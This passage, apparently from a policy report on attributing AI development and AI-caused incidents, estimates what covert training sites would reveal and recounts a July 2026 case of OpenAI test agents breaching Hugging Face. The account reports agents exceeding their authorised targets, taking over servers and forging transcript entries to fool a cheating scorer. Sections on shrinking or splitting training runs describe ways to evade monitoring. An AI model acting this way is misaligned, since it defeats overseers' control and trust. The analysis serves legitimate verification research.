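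A digital signature is harder to forge. The developer keeps a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The developer uses the private key to compute a signature for the file of weights, and anyone can verify that signature with the public key. As long as the private key stays secret, nobody else can feasibly produce a valid signature. Shambaugh's test for anyone claiming to run MJ Rathbun was a simpler version of this idea.

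Changing a single weight invalidates a model's signature, so the signature can't help investigators trace a fine-tuned copy. A fingerprint often survives fine-tuning, but this means it also turns up in models that others fine-tuned without the original developer's involvement. A signature also proves only that the key holder signed the file, not that they trained the model. Signatures best protect an innocent company if it signs everything it releases, because an unsigned model bearing its name then looks suspicious. They don't help identify someone who trains a forbidden model in secret, because that person can leave it unsigned.

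## Whether large training runs are easier to trace than cyber operations

A developer who trains a forbidden model in secret may never release it, so investigators may have no model file to examine and have to look for the training run itself. The physical demands of a large training run are a reason to expect this to be easier than tracing hackers. A hacking group can work from a few laptops and send its traffic through strangers' computers. A large training run usually lasts months and requires thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, a building with enough power and cooling for them, people with rare skills, and a lot of money.

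### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips N depends on the size of the run C in FLOP, the useful operations s that each chip performs per second, and the duration t in seconds:

$$N=\frac{C}{s\,t}$$

Researchers still use the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, as a unit of computing power. In training, it performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so a 90-day run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 160,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site draws about 225 megawatts (MW).

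Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for governing AI internationally. Four of them would ban training above a stated size, but the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so inspectors would have to find very different sites:

| Size of the run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the lowest proposed limit | 320 | 0.45 MW |
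| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 6,400 | 9 MW |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the highest proposed limit | 320,000 | 450 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten allow only about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would reduce the 225 MW to 160.

An evader can shrink the site in several ways. If a newer chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100 for twice the power, the 225 MW run needs 64,000 chips and 180 MW. If the developer keeps the H100s but trains for a year instead of 90 days, it needs only 40,000 of them and 55 MW. Better algorithms might halve the FLOP needed to reach the same ability, which would halve the chips and the power. All three together reduce the site to about 7,900 chips and 22 MW. Training for longer helps most in this example, but the project then has to stay secret four times as long, and its model may be out of date when it is finished.

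Better algorithms also cause a legal problem. If a given ability takes half as much computation as it used to, a limit that once covered dangerous models no longer does. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites each time.

### What a large site gives away

Outsiders can learn about a site from several kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spot:

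| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction and cooling equipment | The tenant and the work the chips do |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load | Whether AI chips cause it, and sites with their own generators |
| Customs and supplier records | Who bought chips and where they went | Smuggling and resale |
| Intelligence gathering | Orders, payments, hiring and chip rentals | Projects that nobody suspects |
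| Whistleblowers and interviews | The purpose of the work and who ordered it | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

A site is easier to identify by its cooling equipment than by its building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit into a building of 2,000 square metres but give off about 10 MW of heat, which requires rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so cooling towers beside a small building stand out. However, a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

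These differences suggest that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW. The 225 MW run is far above that threshold and the 9 MW run is just below it. But the threshold is based on one small test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this weakness, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

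Electricity records are less specific. A power company can see a 10 MW load that runs day and night, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar loads, and some US cryptocurrency mines can draw up to 500 MW. By one estimate, which probably leaves some out, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. If a government searched all of them for one forbidden run, even a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag several innocent sites, perhaps more than a dozen.

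Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because so few companies can make advanced chips. ASML makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If no new chips escaped monitoring, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

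Servers around the world could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it messages and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server that sent the message. But the method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and an owner who extracts the key can use it to send replies from a place where the chip isn't.

Chips that have already been sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to particular sites, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for, six times as many as the 225 MW run needs. Those chips probably belong to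 many different owners, so the figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site and doesn't show that one exists.

Trade records can fail badly when smugglers set out to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is any set of chips with the computing power of one H100.) The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so investigators can reconstruct much of the trade afterwards. But customs officers did not stop those shipments, and the total remains uncertain, with the upper estimate more than five times the lower one.

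### What insiders know

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. His subject is research rather than training, but much of the list applies to both. Only eight of the mechanisms are aimed at covert projects:

- whistleblowers
- intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets
- intelligence gathering to find unknown ones
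- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants and inspections
- public statements by leaders that they expect compliance
- lie detection
- sting operations

Most of the other 20 work only if inspectors already know about the organisation. Twelve, such as resident auditors and automated code checks, apply to declared organisations. Five examine what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

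Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. He suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government might also promise asylum to an informant's family. International inspectors have a weaker record. Any member of the treaty banning chemical weapons can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

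Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also rely heavily on people in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement. They think each layer could verify compliance alone if governments built it fully, but that the three technical layers need much more research before they can withstand a determined cheat. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a project that picks its staff for loyalty.

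A big training project probably needs more insiders than a hacking group does, including builders, electricians and suppliers who have no particular reason to keep the secret. Investigators may lose part of this advantage if, as Scher expects, AI systems take over much of AI research, because the project would then have fewer researchers who might talk.

### Who is using the chips

Location is better evidence of who is responsible for a data centre than of who is behind a cyber operation. An internet address in Shanghai might belong to a hijacked computer controlled from elsewhere, but China's government has authority over any data centre in the city. Investigators could therefore name the state with jurisdiction over a secret site before they knew anything about the organisation inside.

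Renting weakens that inference. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. If each B200 does 2.5 times the work of an H100, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, six times as much as the 9 MW run. A satellite analyst would see only a data centre in Japan. The arrangement was not secret and was legal under US law as of May 2026, so tracing the chips to Tencent would not by itself have shown wrongdoing.

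Companies that rent out chips keep contracts and payment records, so a training run on rented chips can be easier to trace than one in a country that refuses to answer questions. A government could require these companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. A front company might still rent the chips for someone else, or a legitimate customer might give another group its access.

Even when organisations build data centres openly, it can be hard to tell what role each one plays. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. The report identifies 856 organisations involved in the construction. Strider, a business intelligence company, and SCSP, a US policy group, could compile this list because many of the organisations leave public records.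 But a list of builders and investors doesn't show which of them decides what the chips will train.

### What the chips are doing

If inspectors can install a meter at a known site, they may be able to tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions (inference). During training, thousands of chips typically calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify the work from power use if a state was trying to hide it. But *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that detects synchronised training falsely declared as inference, provided that the meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. The method works against most of the disguises considered, and those that hamper it slow training or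 make the model learn less efficiently.

Training lasts for months, so the verifier can build up evidence. One version of the test keeps a running score E, which starts at 1 and tends to rise if the readings fit training better than inference. For an honest site, a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the score will ever reach an alarm level of 1/α:

$$P\left(\max_t E_t\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha$$

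If the verifier sets α at 1%, the alarm goes off at a score of 100, and an honest site has at most a 1% chance of setting it off, however long the verifier watches. Across 1,000 honest sites, that could still mean ten false alarms. In 25 of the cases analysed, the score does not grow on average, so this test would not catch those operators even after years of watching.

The meter can't show what a model is for, since its readings don't reveal whether the developer is training on biology papers or customer-service calls. A run that breaks a FLOP limit may also look the same on the meter as one that trains a permitted model until someone adds up the computation.

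### Training at many small sites

A developer could also split the run across many small sites. With 5,000 chips at each site, the 225 MW run would occupy 32 sites drawing 7 MW each, which is below the level at which satellite detection seems reliable.

Training a model across several sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange updates to it. An update to a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 13 minutes. A training step may last only seconds, so the sites can't exchange everything after each one. Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model and send compressed updates only occasionally. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, trained 20 copies this way. They sent an update every 30 steps and compressed it about 146-fold, from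 288 gigabytes to about two.

That run was still small compared with those in the table above. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model of this size needs about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a trillion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 225 MW run's total. A state could connect its sites with faster lines than Covenant-72B's developers had, but public experiments don't show how much efficiency a run with far more chips would lose.

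Inspectors could make distributed training harder at the sites they know about. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still receive questions and send answers, but could not exchange training updates efficiently with other groups. Inspectors could not impose this limit on hidden chips.

More sites also mean more opportunities to get caught. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the 32 sites, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. With a 2% chance per site, this falls to 48%. One discovery might then expose the others, much as each server that Mandiant examined led it to more of APT1's infrastructure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, makes this argument about network traffic in *Catching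 illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. MIRI accepts that an evader could disguise the connections and add misleading traffic, but still thinks such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. This assumes that its proposed agreement is in force and that the US and China can inspect each other's sites, at random or on suspicion.

Scher works at MIRI too, but he calls secret data centres the hardest part of verifying a research ban. The two views are compatible, because an experiment needs far fewer chips than a large training run. He cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually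 have to test them on more chips.

### Changing a finished model

A developer can also make a model more dangerous after its main training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a training program strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which looks like ordinary use of the model. Separate sites can do this without constant contact, so a meter designed to detect synchronised training might miss much of the work. One of the proposed agreements would ban more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training after the main run. With the same assumptions as before, 32 H100s could reach that limit in 90 days, using less than 50 kilowatts.

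Fine-tuning an open-weight model can take even less. Suppose someone has downloaded a model with 70 billion weights and trains it on 100 million tokens about dangerous viruses:

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times10^{8}=4.2\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This fine-tuning would take about 29 hours on one H100 and less than four on eight. The original developer may have run a visible 225 MW site, but observing that site would not reveal who later downloaded the weights. If the fine-tuned model appeared in public, model fingerprints could link it to the original model but not to the person who fine-tuned it.

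### How likely a hidden site is to be found

Published estimates of what can be detected mostly give a size or a share of the world's chips rather than a detection rate, because nobody has a sample of secret data centres on which to measure one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners weren't trying to hide them. If the owners actively concealed them, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which needs 160,000 H100s for 90 days, would take about 145 days on 100,000, so even a run that large might be hidden.

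*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Heat is unlikely to reveal such a site unless the water is very shallow or calm. But its builders would need cable-laying ships and fabrication yards, and its chips would need a lot of hands-on maintenance during a long run. Observers would therefore be much more likely to notice the construction or maintenance than the finished site, if radar and optical satellites were already watching the ships and yards. An underground site in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could generate their own power and pass the digging off as mining. Its construction would be easier to hide than that of an underwater site, although the finished site might be easier to detect.

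The most optimistic figures come from Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the US and China agree to regulate AI together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres and manufacturers' customer records would reveal the others. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan for a podcast, say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures come from the same project, so they don't independently support each other.

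The AI Futures Project also estimated how much AI computing power China could divert without giving the US unambiguous evidence. If China started a year before the agreement and the US enforced the rules competently, the estimate was between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's total, with 80% confidence. US officials might therefore strongly suspect a diversion and still be unable to prove it.

A 1.5% share of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, nearly twice what the 225 MW run needs. The plan's defence is that a hidden project would be too slow to matter. The AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is a forecast about AI progress rather than detection, and it depends partly on how many new methods the hidden project could learn from everyone else.

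The ratings below are a judgement of how confident outsiders could become without inspection rights:

| What there is to find | That the site or run exists | Who is using the chips | What they are training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open site with over 100,000 chips | High | Moderate, or high with the landlord's records | Low |
| A hidden site of that size | Moderate | Moderate once found | Low |
| A hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips | Low to moderate | Low | Low |
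| A large run spread over many small sites | Low from images, moderate with good chip records | Low until investigators link the sites | Low |
| An experiment or fine-tune on a few chips | Low | Low | Low unless the model appears |

Training is easier to trace than hacking only towards the top left of this table. Even a hacking group as large as APT1 had no building that would have looked suspicious in satellite images, but its victims' records showed what it had stolen. Meters and inspections would raise many of the lower ratings for large sites, and a well-placed informant could raise all of them. Inspection rights would barely raise the ratings in the bottom row, because inspectors wouldn't know which eight chips to check.

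## When the developer's own records identify the actor

Outsiders struggle to tell what a developer's chips are doing, but the developer usually keeps records. In July 2026, such records showed that AI agents OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had told the agents to attack the site. The company learned of their role a week after the attack ended.

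### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and AI models helped it reconstruct the sequence in hours. It thought the agents were running on software designed for security research, but it did not know which language model they used, or even whether the model was open-weight or a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed. The difference mattered because a commercial provider might have had logs of the intruder's requests, whereas someone running an open-weight model on private hardware might have kept none.

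Four days later, Hugging Face still hadn't publicly named a culprit or a type of model, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted. It had good evidence at the technical level but little at higher levels. The agents worked from many short-lived environments, passed instructions through public web services and used a machine that belonged to somebody else's customer. Tracing the connections would often have led to bystanders, as it did with APT1's hop points.

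Some of the traffic did come from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later examined the agents' records and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Hugging Face had turned some of the agents away as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its traffic would not have looked suspicious in itself.

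The data the intruders took was a better clue. According to a passage from Hugging Face's later timeline, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. Both test how well AI models can exploit software flaws. A thief with that much access could have taken far more valuable things, so the choice suggested somebody who wanted to do well on the tests. That would have narrowed the suspects to people who run the tests or take an interest in them. The announcement of 16 July doesn't mention either test, and Hugging Face may not have drawn this conclusion until OpenAI came forward.

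### How the two investigations met

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach as a customer worried that the intruder might have reached its data. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. At first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. While investigating, they found that the agents had been storing files in somebody's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials (keys that give access to accounts or servers) among those files, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them.

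Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the breach. Its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same Organization 1 account. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where other intruders could have found them too. The key to the Organization 1 account had also leaked. OpenAI's report says only that the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. The server name made coincidence much less likely, but an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have attacked Hugging Face from that server.

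OpenAI could exclude that explanation because it had transcripts showing the commands the agents ran and their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do. Intrusion investigators rarely get anything comparable. Mandiant spent years on APT1 and still had to guess which organisation employed the hackers, whereas OpenAI identified its own agents seven days after their last significant attack on Hugging Face.

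A developer's confession still needs checking. Before the fuller reports came out, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent corroborated it, since a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises the model. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's description of how impressive its agents were, but a weaker reason to doubt that they carried out the attack, because Hugging Face had found matching evidence in its own investigation.

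### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, published another 91, according to Fortune (2026). Their report is the one by Wijk and his two co-authors, who spent six days at OpenAI.

The "agent" that Hugging Face had described turned out to be about 700 agents. They belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had found a way to exchange messages on an internal server, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the test.

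Wijk and colleagues could also attribute acts to individual agents. They randomly sampled 100 messages and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the command that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The agents had an attribution problem of their own, because anyone on the message board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign important messages with private keys. At least 19 published the matching public keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages that day. The signatures helped only if recipients checked them, and at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

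The records have gaps, and the agents had tried to falsify them. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful forgeries. Crashes and resets had also erased parts of many transcripts. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to parts of the company's network. They could perhaps have altered the board, though Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the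 scorer.

OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation. It set the period that the outside investigators could examine (26 June to 13 July), supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication. An independent attribution body would need its own right of access to avoid depending on terms set by the developer.

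The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they weren't confident that they would have detected deliberate deception. Their report strongly supports the identification of the culprit, which did not depend on this analysis alone. Its more detailed claims about what the agents were thinking deserve less confidence.

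### Acts that took longer to come out

OpenAI's agents had also done other things they were not supposed to do, some of them two months earlier. This table leaves out failed attempts:

| Act | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 26 May: agents used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials | No date given | No date given | By 26 August |
| 26 June to 4 July: agents took over OpenAI's own software package server | First alert 27 June, takeover confirmed 5 July | 6 July, to the maker of the server software | 5 August |
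| From 9 July: agents took over a customer's rented environment at Modal, a cloud company | Hugging Face knew by 13 July | 13 July to Modal, no date given for the customer | 28 July, without names |
| 9 to 13 July: agents stored files in an Organization 1 user's account | By 20 July | No date given | 28 July, without names |
| 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |

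Self-attribution was quickest for the act that the victim had already made public. In the May cases, agents used six Hugging Face users' credentials to create a repository and set up a small web application on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. The May activity may have been harmless, but the six users would presumably have wanted to know about it.

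On 20 July, a day before it took responsibility for the breach, OpenAI described pausing another unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### When a developer's records are not enough

OpenAI used its own records to establish in days what Hugging Face had been unable to establish from outside. But those records already existed during the attack, when they could have been more useful. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the package server. They shut it down and fixed the flaw, but the incident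 response leaders did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. Tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Even the discovery involved some luck. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have had the evidence for months without looking at it. Without Hugging Face's investigation, the credentials would have shown only that the agents had stolen some keys.

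Other developers may have no records to search. MJ Rathbun's operator made sure that no single model provider could see everything the agent did. An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can delete the logs.

A provider's records are also less conclusive when the user is an outsider. Suppose a paying customer had directed the agents at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have known the customer's account, instructions and payment method. But the customer could have used a false name and a stolen card, so OpenAI would have had to make the same sort of inferences that Mandiant made about Unit 61398 before it could attribute the attack to a foreign intelligence service. Its accusation would also have deserved more scepticism than its confession did, because admitting to a breach is embarrassing, while exposing foreign spies may improve a company's reputation. OpenAI would therefore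 have needed to publish evidence that others could test, such as the addresses and tools the customer used.

Disclosure is the condition that a developer can most easily refuse to meet. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face might have had the name of the company's server, an account full of stolen keys and no explanation. Many people would have suspected the Chinese government. If the company had published transcripts to show that its agents had acted without orders, outsiders would have had trouble checking that the transcripts were complete or even genuine. OpenAI's account was easier to believe because Hugging Face could compare it with its own evidence and the outside investigators could examine transcripts, although their access was limited.

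### Motive when nobody gave the order

Investigators ask about motive partly to narrow the list of suspects and partly to decide how to respond. Hugging Face inferred a motive from what the agents took. According to The Hacker News, the company believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the problems. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its announcement of 21 July.

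The transcripts suggest a stranger purpose. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code that would count as the answer to any of their tasks. But they thought the scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating, so they wanted to find out how it worked and how to fool it. They were mistaken, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and many agents had several reasons:

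| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared servers or credentials | 66 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. They found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something useful.

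None of these reasons came from a person who wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and it instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw in its assigned target. The agents often recognised that they were exceeding those instructions. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Some agents took assignments from others in a loose chain of command, but nobody at OpenAI headed it and no single agent was in charge throughout.

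In Lin's story, a government that wants to prevent the next attack has to find whoever was behind George, the hacker. Here nobody wanted the attack, so it is more useful to ask what made it likely and who could have prevented it. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and its staff had let the tests continue after the June alert. These causes make OpenAI the party whose behaviour has to change.

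The outside investigation did not cover the model's training, so it is less clear how the model learned to misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that do cover training and establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

A company or government that ordered an attack could also claim that its agent had acted on its own in a test that went wrong. The intrusion might look the same to the victim either way. The agent's instructions could show that this was false, but the accused would hold them.

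## Accusing a project under way and accusing a finished attack

When Hugging Face began looking for its intruder, it already knew that somebody had broken in, and it had records of what they had done. Once an attack is over, investigators have a victim, some damage and evidence that no longer changes much.

A suspected AI project may not exist at all, so investigators learn less from clearing a suspect than they would after an attack. If one of 50 groups must have carried out an attack and investigators clear 49, the remaining group is the culprit. But if a government inspects 49 of 50 data centres and finds nothing wrong, there may well be nothing wrong at the last one either.

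The project may also exist but be harmless, because permitted and forbidden work can look the same in their early stages. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* points out that intrusions similarly begin in much the same way whatever the hackers intend, until they activate a payload, the part of an operation that does the damage. Officials therefore struggle to decide how much effort to put into an early investigation. With AI, there may not even be a plan to discover, because a company can train a general-purpose model before anyone decides to use it for weapons research.

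Exposure can also change a project. A developer who learns that a rival is watching can switch its chips to answering customers' questions and, within minutes, send the weights elsewhere, whereas an attacker can delete logs but can't undo the attack. An accusation against a developer may therefore be true when it is made but look false by the time inspectors arrive.

So the main question becomes what the project is for and how far along it is, rather than who is responsible. Progress matters because a project two years from completion leaves time for diplomacy, while one a month away may not. Mistakes can also do more harm. A government that blames the wrong country for a finished attack can withdraw the accusation, but it can't undo an air strike on a data centre that it later learns was only running a chatbot.

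### One prohibited project among 50

Suppose that intelligence agencies know of 50 large AI projects and that exactly one is prohibited. Their method of detection catches a prohibited project 90% of the time and wrongly flags a permitted one 5% of the time. On average it flags 0.9 guilty projects and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 innocent ones, or about 3.4 in all. The chance that a flagged project is guilty is

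$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+2.45}\approx 27\%$$

A government that accused every flagged project would be wrong nearly three times out of four. This table shows what a second source of the same accuracy adds. In the last row, the second source also flags half of the innocent projects that the first one flagged:

| Evidence required | Guilty projects flagged | Innocent projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is guilty |
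|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.9 | 2.45 | 27% |
| Two independent sources | 0.81 | 0.12 | 87% |
| Two sources with overlapping errors | 0.81 | 1.2 | 40% |

Requiring both sources to agree raises the chance of missing the prohibited project from 10% to 19%. The example also makes attribution look easier than it would be, because real agencies wouldn't know that a prohibited project existed. If there were an even chance that all 50 were innocent, the 27% would fall to 15% and the 87% to 77%. If all 50 were innocent, an agency relying on one source would still have a 92% chance of flagging at least one of them.

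It is hard to get independent evidence from sources that all measure size. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the US noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. Satellite pictures of new cooling towers would seem to confirm this mistaken conclusion, because a cloud service needs cooling too. An engineer who had seen the training plan would be a far better second source, because whatever misled the analysts about the chips would probably not mislead the engineer.

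### Volt Typhoon

In cybersecurity, the nearest equivalent to an unfinished AI project is an intrusion that hasn't yet caused damage. One example is the work of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies describe as sponsored by the Chinese state. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners in four allied countries warned about the group in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (CISA, 2024). The group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

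The US agencies stated the hackers' identity as fact but gave a confidence level for their purpose. They judged with high confidence that the group was "pre-positioning" itself to disrupt the equipment that runs physical processes such as water treatment. They expected the group to do so only in a major crisis or conflict with the US.

They had no intercepted order to show the public, so they argued from the group's targets and behaviour. Some victims were small organisations that mattered mainly because they provided critical services to larger ones or to important places. Once inside, the hackers explored the network and then did very little. Security companies had also seen them steal passwords and explore networks without taking other data. But they came back for fresh passwords. At one organisation they probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years,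 which suggests they wanted to keep their access. In some cases they tried the manufacturers' default passwords on industrial equipment, and in one they reached a control system and could have moved on to another.

The agencies concluded that this behaviour was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". That is a reasonable argument by elimination, because a spy would have little reason to spend years in a network and take nothing. But Volt Typhoon deleted selected logs to hide its activity, so investigators may not have seen everything it took. They also can't tell from this evidence whether China's leaders planned to attack or wanted an option they might never use, because both would require the same preparations.

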